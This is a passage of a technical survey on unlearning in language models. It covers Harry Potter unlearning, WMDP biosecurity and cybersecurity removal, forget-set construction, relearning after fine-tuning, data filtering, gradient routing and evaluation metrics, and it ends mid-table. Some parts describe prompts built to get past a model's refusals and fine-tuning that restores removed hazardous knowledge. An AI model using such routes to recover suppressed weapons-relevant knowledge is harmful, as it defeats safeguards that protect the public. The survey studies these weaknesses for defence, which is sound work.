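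$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}}\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\alpha$ was 5. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 10 and "her" at 8, and the extra training raises "Ron" to 11 without changing "her". The formula lowers "Ron" to 5, so "her" becomes the prediction.

This did not work well where the original model was already almost certain of a name. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They replaced these expressions in the text, recorded the original model's next-token scores, and used them in place of $v_{\text{base}}$. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the original text with the generic predictions as the correct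 answers.

Fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time, compared with 184,000 hours for the original training of Llama 2 7B. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only from 44.0% to 41.4%. But the model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. The forget set contained the novels and generated discussions of them, but no material on merchandise or the theme park. Eldan and Russinovich suspect this is why some knowledge survived. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) also found that, after unlearning had apparently succeeded, the model could still give facts about the series when a question was phrased differently.

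Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would work as well on non-fiction. A textbook has fewer distinctive names to replace and teaches many ideas that no single word identifies.

Li and colleagues studied the unlearning of real-world knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. They left out the most dangerous information and asked about knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related to it. To check that this works as a proxy, they also tested models on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

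The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%. The Zephyr and Yi results are from Li and colleagues, who used CUT, the early version of RMU. The Llama results are from Xu and colleagues, who used RMU and the same official forget sets.

| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
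| Yi 34B, CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.1 → 28.4 | 47.2 → 26.3 | 63.8 → 59.1 |

On biosecurity, the best of three older methods left Zephyr at 45.2% and removed more of its general knowledge than CUT did. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' internal representations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. This suggests that CUT did more than suppress answers the models still represented internally. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

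WMDP is still a standard test and RMU a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports a method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU does while keeping MMLU scores slightly higher.

### A textbook written to be forgotten

Experts chose the subfields, databases and search terms for the WMDP forget sets, and a developer would have to repeat that work for every new domain. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the experts with a language model that needs only the domain's name. GPT-4o-mini divides the domain into 10 subdomains. For each one, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for 800 in total. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each bullet point. The developer splits the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest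 as the forget set.

Zhu and colleagues compared these textbooks with the experts' forget sets and two cheaper alternatives. One consists of key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed when given a keyword, and the other of web texts that it had picked out as relevant. For Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels took the place of an expert set. They ran three unlearning algorithms on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B: RMU, representation rerouting (RR), which also alters internal representations, and ELM, which trains the model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject. To score the results, they used

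$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2} S_f + \tfrac{1}{2} S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the target questions and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability. A higher $U$ is better. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and algorithm, calculated from their results.

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
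| Experts' set or novels | 22.5 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Keyword facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |
| Filtered web text | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |

The columns are not comparable with one another, because the models started closer to chance on cybersecurity and had less accuracy to lose.

In biosecurity, the experts' set beat the textbook in five of the six combinations. The textbook's lead in cybersecurity comes from a single combination, in which RR with the experts' set reduced Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 50.2% to 3.7%. Without that combination, the experts' set is slightly ahead, at 17.6 to 16.8. The textbook is therefore a fair substitute where no expert set exists, though it performs worse in biosecurity.

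For Harry Potter, unlearning worked better with the textbook than with the novels in all six combinations. When Zhu and colleagues ran RMU on Llama 3 with excerpts from the novels, accuracy on questions about the series fell from 75.6% to 36.8%, and the GSM8K score fell from 75.3% to 20.6%. With the textbook, accuracy on the series fell to 26.2% and the GSM8K score only to 73.3%. The novels are mostly dialogue and description in ordinary English, so an algorithm that trains against every sentence probably damages the model's ordinary English too. A textbook about them has more facts about the series in each sentence.

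The intermediate steps make the text more varied, which seems to help in some domains. When Zhu and colleagues left out the subdomains, levels and bullet points, the average $U$ fell from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter. It hardly changed for cybersecurity, falling from 17.3 to 16.9.

### Asking the model about a field

A textbook written by GPT-4o-mini may include material the target model never learned and omit material it did. BiForget therefore has the target model write its own forget set. The model lists concepts, characters or other items in the domain, and BiForget inserts these seeds into prompts for questions and answers or short informative texts. It keeps only the output that $\phi$ assigns to the domain. As with statements, it stops when new texts no longer make the set noticeably more varied.

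This rule can't detect a subfield that is missing from the seeds, so BiForget adds a round of probing. It collects 1,000 samples with prompts meant to get past the model's refusals. It also has the model write question-answer pairs about the domain and keeps those whose least likely tokens still have a fairly high probability, which is a sign of memorization. Xu and colleagues also limited this part to 1,000 samples. Generating the whole Harry Potter set took about five hours on one GPU.

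They tested the method on Llama 3 8B. These are the results with RMU:

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Official WMDP set | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| Textbook | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |

BiForget removed more biosecurity knowledge than the official set, with less damage to general knowledge and well under half as much text. It removed less cybersecurity knowledge. With ELM and OBLIVIATE, BiForget also removed more in biosecurity and less in cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were lower than with the official set, by about 4 points with ELM and less than 1 with OBLIVIATE. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker cybersecurity results to the model's poor knowledge of the subject, which limits the quality of the texts it can write about it. If they are right, a model can write a good forget set for itself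 mainly in fields it already knows well.

The result for the textbook depends heavily on the settings. When Zhu and colleagues ran RMU with their biosecurity textbook on Llama 3 8B, the model still answered 49.2% of the target questions correctly, with no average loss of general ability. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the target score fell to 33.0%, but the model lost almost 19 points on MMLU. A ranking of forget sets may therefore partly reflect how aggressively each team applied the algorithm.

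Xu and colleagues also measured how close each forget set is to its domain, but this measure did not predict how well unlearning worked. In biosecurity, the textbook was closer than the official set, yet unlearning with it removed less knowledge under all three algorithms. This may be because they measured distance after projecting the texts into two dimensions with t-SNE, which often distorts distances.

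The Harry Potter experiment, unlike the WMDP tests, has a retrained reference, because the target model had learned the novels in fine-tuning. The reference scored 28.9 on questions about the books and 74.5 on the retain set. After unlearning, every combination of algorithm and forget set scored 15.3 or lower on the books, so all of them forgot more than was needed to match the reference. The highest score on the retain set was 20.8, only 28% of the reference's score, and came from using BiForget's data with a version of NPO that adds a KL retain term. Whenever the algorithm included a retain term, BiForget's data preserved more of the retain-set score than the novels or the textbook did.

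### The border with permitted knowledge

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell, which a model should keep. The highest is instructions for a weapon. The middle level is expert knowledge, such as advanced virology, that someone would need to understand those instructions. WMDP tests this middle level, which Li and colleagues want to remove so that the most dangerous knowledge becomes unusable.

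Virologists and security professionals need the expert knowledge that unlearning removes. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a provider could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users. Experts would then still have access to that knowledge, but only if the provider can decide whom to approve and keeps control of both models.

CUT also removed knowledge that should have been kept. Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, and it still did well in college biology and college computer science. But its scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, where the test uses introductory questions that a student might ask. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gives the algorithm little information for distinguishing ordinary virology from weapons research.

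Li and colleagues prepared retain sets on biology and computing for this purpose, but CUT worked better with unrelated text. Training on acceptable virology can bring back the knowledge that the forget loss is meant to remove. The retain data that would best preserve acceptable knowledge close to the removed field are therefore also the most likely to undo the unlearning.

The choice of forget set affects both how much of the target field the model loses and how much knowledge outside that field it keeps. The next table shows the results when Zhu and colleagues used RR to remove biosecurity knowledge from Mistral.

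| Forget set | Hazardous biology | College biology | College medicine | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Experts' set | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| Textbook | 31.8 | 56.7 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| Keyword facts | 37.5 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Filtered web text | 37.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 28.6 |

Unlearning with filtered web text removed all the model's measurable knowledge of college biology and medicine, yet left more hazardous knowledge than unlearning with the experts' set. The experts' set came close to what a developer would want, but not reliably. With the same set and algorithm, Llama 3's scores fell from 74.3% to 57.6% in college biology and from 63.0% to 43.0% in college medicine.

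A broad test such as MMLU can miss this kind of damage because only a few of its 57 subjects are close to the removed field. When Zhu and colleagues used RR with keyword facts to remove cybersecurity from Mistral, its overall MMLU score fell by less than a point, but its score in computer security fell from 66.0% to 51.7%.

In *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning* (2026), Zhong, Liu and Zhu tested whether unlearning Harry Potter also affected knowledge of neighbouring subjects. One was *Fantastic Beasts*, which is set in the same fictional world but was not part of the unlearning request. The original model answered 57.3% of the multiple-choice questions about these subjects correctly. NGDiff, a method that balances the gradients for forgetting and retaining, reduced this to 37.7% without changing the MMLU score. MOLLM, another gradient method, preserved knowledge of the neighbouring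 subjects, but the model still reproduced much of the wording of correct answers about Harry Potter, scoring 19.9 compared with 32.1 before unlearning.

The method from Zhong and colleagues reduced that score to 2.7 and kept accuracy on the neighbouring subjects at 58.5%. It rewrites all the training data as questions and answers and adds pairs of examples from either side of the border between the removed field and its neighbours. A language model chose the neighbouring subjects for training, so the result shows that a developer can protect neighbours identified in advance. They did not test neighbours of a kind missing from the training data.

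### Relearning

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and a little training often restores what unlearning removed. Sondej, Yang and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments for *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025). Almost all the methods they tried raised the loss on the forget set, but further training on that material typically brought the loss back down immediately.

They suspect that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge without erasing them. Once a part is inactive, gradients no longer reach it, so more unlearning cannot change it. Their method, MUDMAN, therefore keeps a copy of the model and continues to train it on the forget set, which keeps the knowledge active. It calculates the unlearning gradient $g_u$ on this copy, scales it to a constant size, and compares it with the gradient $g_r$ that would improve the main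 model on the retain set. For each weight, the update is

$$g = m\,g_u, \qquad m = \mathbf{1}\left[g_u\,g_r > 0\right]$$

where $m$ is 1 if the two gradients point the same way for that weight and 0 if they do not. MUDMAN thus changes a weight only if the change should also help on the retain set, or at least not harm it. Other methods usually let the damage happen and try to repair it with the retain loss.

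Sondej and colleagues measured success by a model's WMDP biosecurity score after a fixed amount of further training on biology texts. A model without unlearning scored 43.5% after the same training. They report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, by 40%. However, they removed TAR's first step to simplify the comparison, and their largest model had only about a billion parameters.

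They also limited the drop in MMLU score to one percentage point, but excluded all questions about biology and health from that test. A developer therefore cannot tell from their results how much permitted biology knowledge the model lost in exchange for its resistance.

Relearning is hard to interpret when the further training includes the tested facts, because the model may be recovering old knowledge or learning it as a new model would. For future work, Sondej and colleagues recommend training on some facts and testing whether different ones return. Another solution is to compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the field.

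### Keeping the field out of training

Li and colleagues mention filtering the training data as an alternative to unlearning, but object that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much fine-tuning that would take. They filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data, using a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to examine those more closely. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data.

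The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so removing a field from the weights offers little protection if the model can look it up.

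Filtering applies the function $\phi$ to the entire training corpus, so its errors matter more than those in a forget set. If the classifier misses a hazardous text, the model trains on it, and if it rejects a harmless one, the model loses permitted knowledge. The developer also has to choose the field before training. Filtering cannot remove knowledge from an existing model, and adding a second field to the filter means retraining from scratch.

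Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, allows the model to train on the field but confines what it learns to parameters that the developer can delete. Divide the weights into a general part $\theta_g$ and a part $\theta_q$ set aside for the domain. In a simplified form, the update to the general part for a text $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta_g = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \phi(x) = q \\ -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_g} \ell(x;\theta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

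where $\ell$ is now the ordinary training loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. Texts that the developer has labelled as belonging to the domain can change only $\theta_q$. After training, the developer sets $\theta_q$ to zero.

Labelling errors can do less harm with this method than with filtering. Once $\theta_q$ holds much of the domain's knowledge, the model tends to use $\theta_q$ for unlabelled texts on the same subject, so some of what it learns from them is also stored there.

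Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved form of gradient routing in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed biology from a small model trained on the English Wikipedia, and one of two languages from a model trained on synthetic bilingual text. When some labels were wrong, their method balanced forgetting and retaining better than either data filtering or an earlier form of gradient routing. Restoring the removed knowledge to its original level took seven times as many further training steps after their method as after RMU.

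A provider could keep two versions of such a model, one with $\theta_q$ for approved researchers and one without it for everyone else, as Li and colleagues proposed for unlearning. Both versions would come from a single training run, whereas filtering would require a separate model for the researchers. The biology experiments used a model far smaller than any commercial one, so they do not show whether a large model would confine knowledge of a field to $\theta_q$ equally well.

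## What counts as success at each level

A provider that keeps one version of a model with knowledge of virology and one meant to lack it has to decide whether the second has lost that knowledge. Researchers judge unlearning by three standards. Under the deletion standard, nobody can tell the unlearned model from one retrained without the target data. Under the elicitation standard, nobody can get the content out of the model, however they ask. Under the ability standard, the model can no longer do what the knowledge allowed it to do, whatever data it learned that knowledge from.

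Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a local newspaper's court reports and tests the result with 200 four-choice questions about the cases. A model retrained without the reports scores 45%, above the 25% expected from guessing, because other papers covered some of the trials and some of the wrong answers are implausible. Three unlearning methods produce models that score 45%, 25% and 10%.

The model at 45% meets the deletion standard, as far as this test can show. It still contains a good deal of information about the trials, but so does the model that never trained on the reports. The model at 25% meets the ability standard, but it has also lost what it learned from the other papers, so anyone who compares it with the reference model can tell them apart.

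The model at 10% meets neither standard. Random guessing would get about 50 questions right, give or take 6, and this model gets 20. When the reference scores 45%, such a low score shows that the model can identify many of the right answers and selects others instead. An attacker could rule out whatever the model picks and guess among the other three answers, which would be right 30% of the time.

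None of these scores shows whether the model meets the elicitation standard, because a multiple-choice question already contains the answer. The developer would also have to ask, without offering answer choices, what sentence a defendant received.

An example-level request calls for the deletion standard, because pushing the model's performance below the reference would remove knowledge it learned from other people's records. A record's presence in the training data can also be sensitive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a diagnostic model, where anyone who can tell that the model was trained on a patient's record can connect the patient with the disease.

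A statement-level request calls for the elicitation standard, since a model retrained without one copy of a song may still have learned to recite it from other copies. An entity-level request calls for the same standard, applied to every question anyone might ask about the person. If she appears in only a few records, the deletion standard requires nearly the same result and also rules out a conspicuous refusal to talk about her. A domain-level request made for safety calls for the ability standard, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous if it learned how from texts outside the forget set.

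### Removing data and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers and policymakers often confuse removing the influence of certain data from a model's weights with suppressing certain content in its outputs. A method that achieves one does not necessarily achieve the other.

Developers can reliably remove only discrete pieces of data, and they have to do it before training. Even then, the model may produce the removed content by generalizing from the remaining data. For example, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may generate one that wasn't in its training data. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, who appears in some of the personal photographs it was trained on.

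A developer could remove more data, but there is no clear place to stop. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, the developer could delete the official images, then photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and eventually everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The retrained model used as a reference therefore depends on which data the developer chooses to remove, and no algorithm can make that choice.

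Suppressing a model's outputs can leave the information in its weights. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman even needs information about Spiderman to recognize them. Users can also supply information the model lacks. If a prompt includes a person's age and address, a model that never trained on her data may infer her health from what it learned about similar people.

Depending on the case, the law may require removing data or limiting what a system shows. If a person complains that a company used her data without consent, retraining without the data may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about her. In a 2019 case, by contrast, the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data, according to Bogen and colleagues.

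One test in US copyright law is whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work. Bogen and colleagues reject the tempting defense that a company's model would have produced the same picture without the plaintiff's work in its training data. They point out that a model retrained without that work may still have learned from copies or derivative works. Training also involves chance, so a different output from the retrained model wouldn't prove the plaintiff's case either.

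They conclude that suppression is often what people actually want, and that regulators should expect reasonable efforts, not perfect results. Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction but sort methods by intent. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and training to refuse as suppression, but add that many removal methods may in practice only suppress. They think data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge.

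Suppressing harmful knowledge is enough only while the provider controls the weights, because a model can relearn what was suppressed. A request to unlearn a whole field therefore requires more than suppression. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data suggest that removal can work for much of a field, although Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a field's boundaries well.

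### Comparing a model with its reference

TOFU's forget quality applies the deletion standard. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ in the same form. For Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase says that her primary literary genre is historical fiction, and one wrong answer says that it is romance. The truth ratio is

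$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$, so the exponent prevents long answers from scoring lower just for their length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model favours the truth. The paraphrase is there because training may have raised the probability of one particular wording.

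The next step is to compute the ratio for every question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. Its statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{reference}}(r) \right|$$

If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8 and 40% of the reference model's are, the gap at that point is 0.2. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

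Maini and colleagues preferred the truth ratio to plain probabilities because two models that never trained on the forget set can assign different probabilities to the same answer. They also wanted to detect models that refuse to answer but still assign higher probabilities to true answers than to false ones.

The main weakness of forget quality is that the p-value can be high just because there were too few questions. By the usual approximation, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with the 40 questions on two authors, which would count as good forgetting. With the 400 questions on 20 authors, the same gap gives a p-value below one in a million. Forget quality also doesn't measure whether the model still works. In the original experiments, no method reached 0.05 on two authors, and the models that scored well on larger forget sets had become unusable.

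*MUSE* uses a wider set of tests, on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Three of its six criteria represent what the owner of the data would want:

- **No verbatim memorization.** The model receives the beginning of a passage from the forget set, and the score measures how much of the wording of its continuation matches the original.
- **No knowledge memorization.** The model answers questions about the forget set, and the score again measures matching words.
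- **No privacy leakage.** Membership inference should not reveal that the forget set was in the training data.

The other three concern the provider. The model should remain useful, and unlearning should work for large forget sets and for several requests in a row.

For privacy leakage, Lee and colleagues use the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random forgotten text above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing. They compare the unlearned model with the reference:

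$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the reference AUC is 0.5, AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1 both differ from it by 80%. At 0.9, the model still assigns the forgotten texts a higher probability than texts it wasn't trained on, while at 0.1, unlearning has made them so improbable that they stand out from those texts.

Most of the eight algorithms reduced both kinds of memorization, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the most effective at removing memorized content, yet it often leaked membership and made the model much less useful.

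The six criteria combine two standards that can conflict. Lee and colleagues say the model should be unable to answer questions about the forget set but should also behave like the retrained reference. Their retain set for the novels comes from a fan wiki about Harry Potter. A reference trained on the wiki can probably answer some questions about the books, so a model that matched it could answer them too.

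### Why single records are hard to audit

A model's loss on a text depends mostly on how predictable the text is. A model can have a low loss on a standard weather report it never trained on and a high loss on an unusual poem it did train on. Training on one text among billions usually changes the model's loss on that text only slightly.

Stronger attacks correct for this by training many reference models to estimate what the loss would be with and without the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used this method on models with up to a billion parameters, training the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

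Weak evidence from single texts adds up over many. Suppose the scores of unseen texts follow a normal distribution, and those of training texts follow the same distribution shifted upward by $\delta$ standard deviations. If an auditor averages the scores of $m$ independent texts that were either all in the training data or all outside it, then

$$\text{AUC}_m = \Phi\left(\delta\sqrt{m/2}\right)$$

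where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows what this gives for a test that reaches 0.70 on single texts and for a weaker one that reaches 0.55.

| Texts in the group | Stronger test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a 1% false-alarm rate, the stronger test detects only about 6% of single training texts but 84% of groups of 20. A model that had unlearned nothing would therefore usually pass a test on one page, so the page's owner has much less chance of catching a provider that ignored her request than a publisher with thousands of articles does.

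The calculation assumes that the two groups of texts differ only in whether the model trained on them. If the forgotten articles are also older than the unseen ones, or differ in style, averaging amplifies that difference too. Comparing with the reference, as PrivLeak does, partly corrects for this. For a single record, an auditor may do better to inspect the provider's procedure or plant a signal in advance, as in the Gaussian-poison test.

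### Eliciting the content

Tests of the elicitation standard often measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces, usually with ROUGE. The score can include matches on words that have nothing to do with the fact. If the right answer is "Monica Hughes was born on 21 March 1987", a model that gives another date in the same sentence still gets most of the words right.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in various formats and wordings, and 30 similar models without those facts. A good measure should give every model in the first group a higher score than any in the second. For ROUGE, the AUC between the groups was 0.79, so the model without the facts scored higher in about a fifth of the pairs.

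Dorna and colleagues also argue that a verdict should stay the same after harmless changes to the model, such as quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. They cite earlier work in which a model that had passed PrivLeak failed it after quantization. ROUGE did fairly well on their quantization test, scoring 0.93, but scored only 0.48 on relearning. Many unlearned models recovered the facts faster than the reference model learned them, although their ROUGE scores had indicated that the facts were gone.

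When the target is a text, extraction probability is more precise than ROUGE, and a threshold as low as CleanSlate's also detects passages that the model rarely reproduces. But extraction probability misses close paraphrases, and it can count a repetitive chorus as memorized even if the model never trained on it.

For facts, averaging over questions can hide leaks. Suppose a developer asks ten questions about each fact, and each question has an independent 10% chance of revealing it. The average leak rate is 10%, but only 35% of the facts survive all ten questions. A stricter measure counts a fact as forgotten only if no question reveals it:

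$$\text{forgotten share} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\,\prod_{q \in Q_j}\left(1 - \rho_{jq}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of target facts, $Q_j$ is the set of questions about fact $j$, and $\rho_{jq}$ is 1 if the answer to $q$ reveals fact $j$ and 0 otherwise. This suits an entity-level request, since one answer is enough to disclose an address.

The measure still depends on someone thinking of the right questions, and it gets stricter with more questions. With eight four-option questions per fact, a model that guesses would appear to reveal 90% of the facts, because it would answer at least one question correctly for each of them. The questions therefore have to be open-ended, and the developer should also run them on a reference model to see how many facts a model can get right by luck or from other sources.

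### Five measures on the same models

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is the usual test of the ability standard, as in WMDP. The test is easy to run and score, but Bogen and colleagues object that it doesn't measure whether a model can reason about dangerous information that a user supplies. A model can also score low because it no longer works at all.

*K-Bench*, a benchmark by Yu, Jiang and colleagues (September 2026), shows how much the verdict on unlearning depends on the measure. They trained models on 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, then tried to remove 1,000 of them. For each base model, they also trained a reference model on the other 4,000. The table gives results for Mistral 7B. Recall measures how well the model reproduces the secrets, the agent column measures how much of them a version with tools discloses, and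 usefulness is TOFU's measure of what the model can still do.

| Model | Recall | Four-option questions | Membership AUC | Agent leaks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 25% | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 0.61 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Training to refuse | 0.20 | 58% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
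| Retrained reference | 0.05 | 14% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

NPO almost matches the reference on recall, but the model still answers 40% of the four-option questions correctly. Its membership AUC of 0.21 means that the forgotten records look less like training data than records it was never trained on. Gradient ascent destroys the model, which therefore scores exactly at chance, recalls nothing and leaks nothing.

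The reference scored 14% on the four-option questions, where chance is 25%. The references for the other two base models scored 11% and 13%, while base models that had trained on none of the people scored 24% to 26%. One possible explanation is that the wrong options were facts about people in the retain set, which the references had trained on and so were more likely to choose. A score of 10% would therefore not show avoidance here, although it does in the court reports example. To detect avoidance, a developer has to compare the model's score with its reference's score, not only with chance.

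The membership test worked unusually well before unlearning, with AUCs of 0.93 to 1.00 for the three base models, which had trained on the same records for four rounds shortly before the test. The results of Hayes and colleagues are a better guide to what an auditor could detect in a model's original training data.

Yu and colleagues also claim that benchmarks such as TOFU count a refusal as forgetting. This is true of tests that check only the answer, but their own results contradict it for the forget quality metric, which distinguished all five unlearning methods they tried, including training to refuse, from the reference model.

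### Leaks outside the answer

*K-Bench* mainly tests agents, systems in which a language model reasons in steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a database. Yu and colleagues count a secret as leaked if it appears in the written reasoning, the commands to the tools, the tools' results, the retrieved passages, the final answer, or a summary requested afterwards.

When Llama 3.1 8B had learned the secrets in training, its final answers alone revealed them for 15% of queries. The answers and summaries together revealed them for 68%, so a developer who read only the answers would have missed most of the leaks.

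In another test, the secrets were in a database that the agent could consult. StaR, a method that filters the agent's reasoning, reduced leaks in the final answers from 83% to 46%. But the true values still appeared in the database results, so the total leak rate stayed at about 86%. Whether this matters depends on who can read those results. An ordinary user may see only the answer, but an employee with access to the logs can see the database results too.

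When the secret was in the prompt or an external store, Llama leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries, while TOFU and *MUSE* detected no leaks. Those secrets were never in the weights, so the leaks are not a failure of unlearning. They still matter to a person who asks a company to erase her data, because the company also has to clear its databases and search indexes.

Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published methods on secrets stored in a model's weights, and none demonstrably removed them. Many left the agent unable to complete its tasks, which can also stop leaks. The tests may put these methods at a disadvantage, because some train the model on plain questions and answers, which alone can disrupt an agent's format.

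The most effective intervention, ECO, detects when a question is about a protected person and replaces the person's name with noise before the model processes the question. With ECO, leaks from Llama's weights fell from 68% to 0.3%, and answers about other people were unaffected. This nearly meets the elicitation standard for a model that a provider runs itself, but it does not meet the deletion standard because the weights stay the same.

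The table matches each level with its main standard and the tests that fit it.

| Level | Standard | Test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nobody can tell the model from the retrained reference | Membership inference or forget quality, compared with the reference; an audit of the procedure | Statistical tests have little power on a single record |
| Statement | Nobody can elicit the statement or text | Extraction probability for texts; open questions in many wordings for facts | Untested wordings and facts that imply the target |
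| Entity | No question reveals anything about the person | Open questions, counting a fact as forgotten only if none reveals it; a check of tools and summaries | Facts nobody thought to ask about; refusals that reveal the request |
| Domain | The ability is gone | Accuracy compared with chance and a reference, before and after further training | Open-ended tasks, information in the prompt, and models that fail because they are broken |

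## The same methods tested at several levels

Most papers test unlearning at only one level, so comparing how a method handles single facts and whole people usually means comparing papers that used different models, data and measures. Savelli and colleagues designed FAME to avoid this problem. They ran the same methods on the same invented people twice, once to remove whole people and once to remove only some facts about them.

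### One cast of actors, two requests

FAME contains 1,000 invented actors and film directors, 200 in each of five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish). Each has 20 facts: five about background, seven about career, three about achievements, and five personal ones such as an address or a phone number. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each biography around details that the team had drawn in advance, then turned every fact into one question and answer. Each person appears in only one language, so FAME doesn't test whether facts removed in Italian are still available in German.

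For requests about whole people, the team put all of an actor's facts into a single set, which was either the forget set, the retain set, or a test set that the model never trained on. For requests about single facts, they divided each actor's facts among the three sets, so a model might have to forget Monica Hughes's date of birth but retain her first film role. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B separately for each kind of request, trained reference models without the forget set, and ran each unlearning method for one pass over the data.

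The table shows the 1B model's SacreBLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. SacreBLEU measures how closely the model's answers matched the wording of the correct ones by counting shared word sequences. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set is a baseline.

| Method | Forgotten people | Kept people | Forgotten facts | Kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
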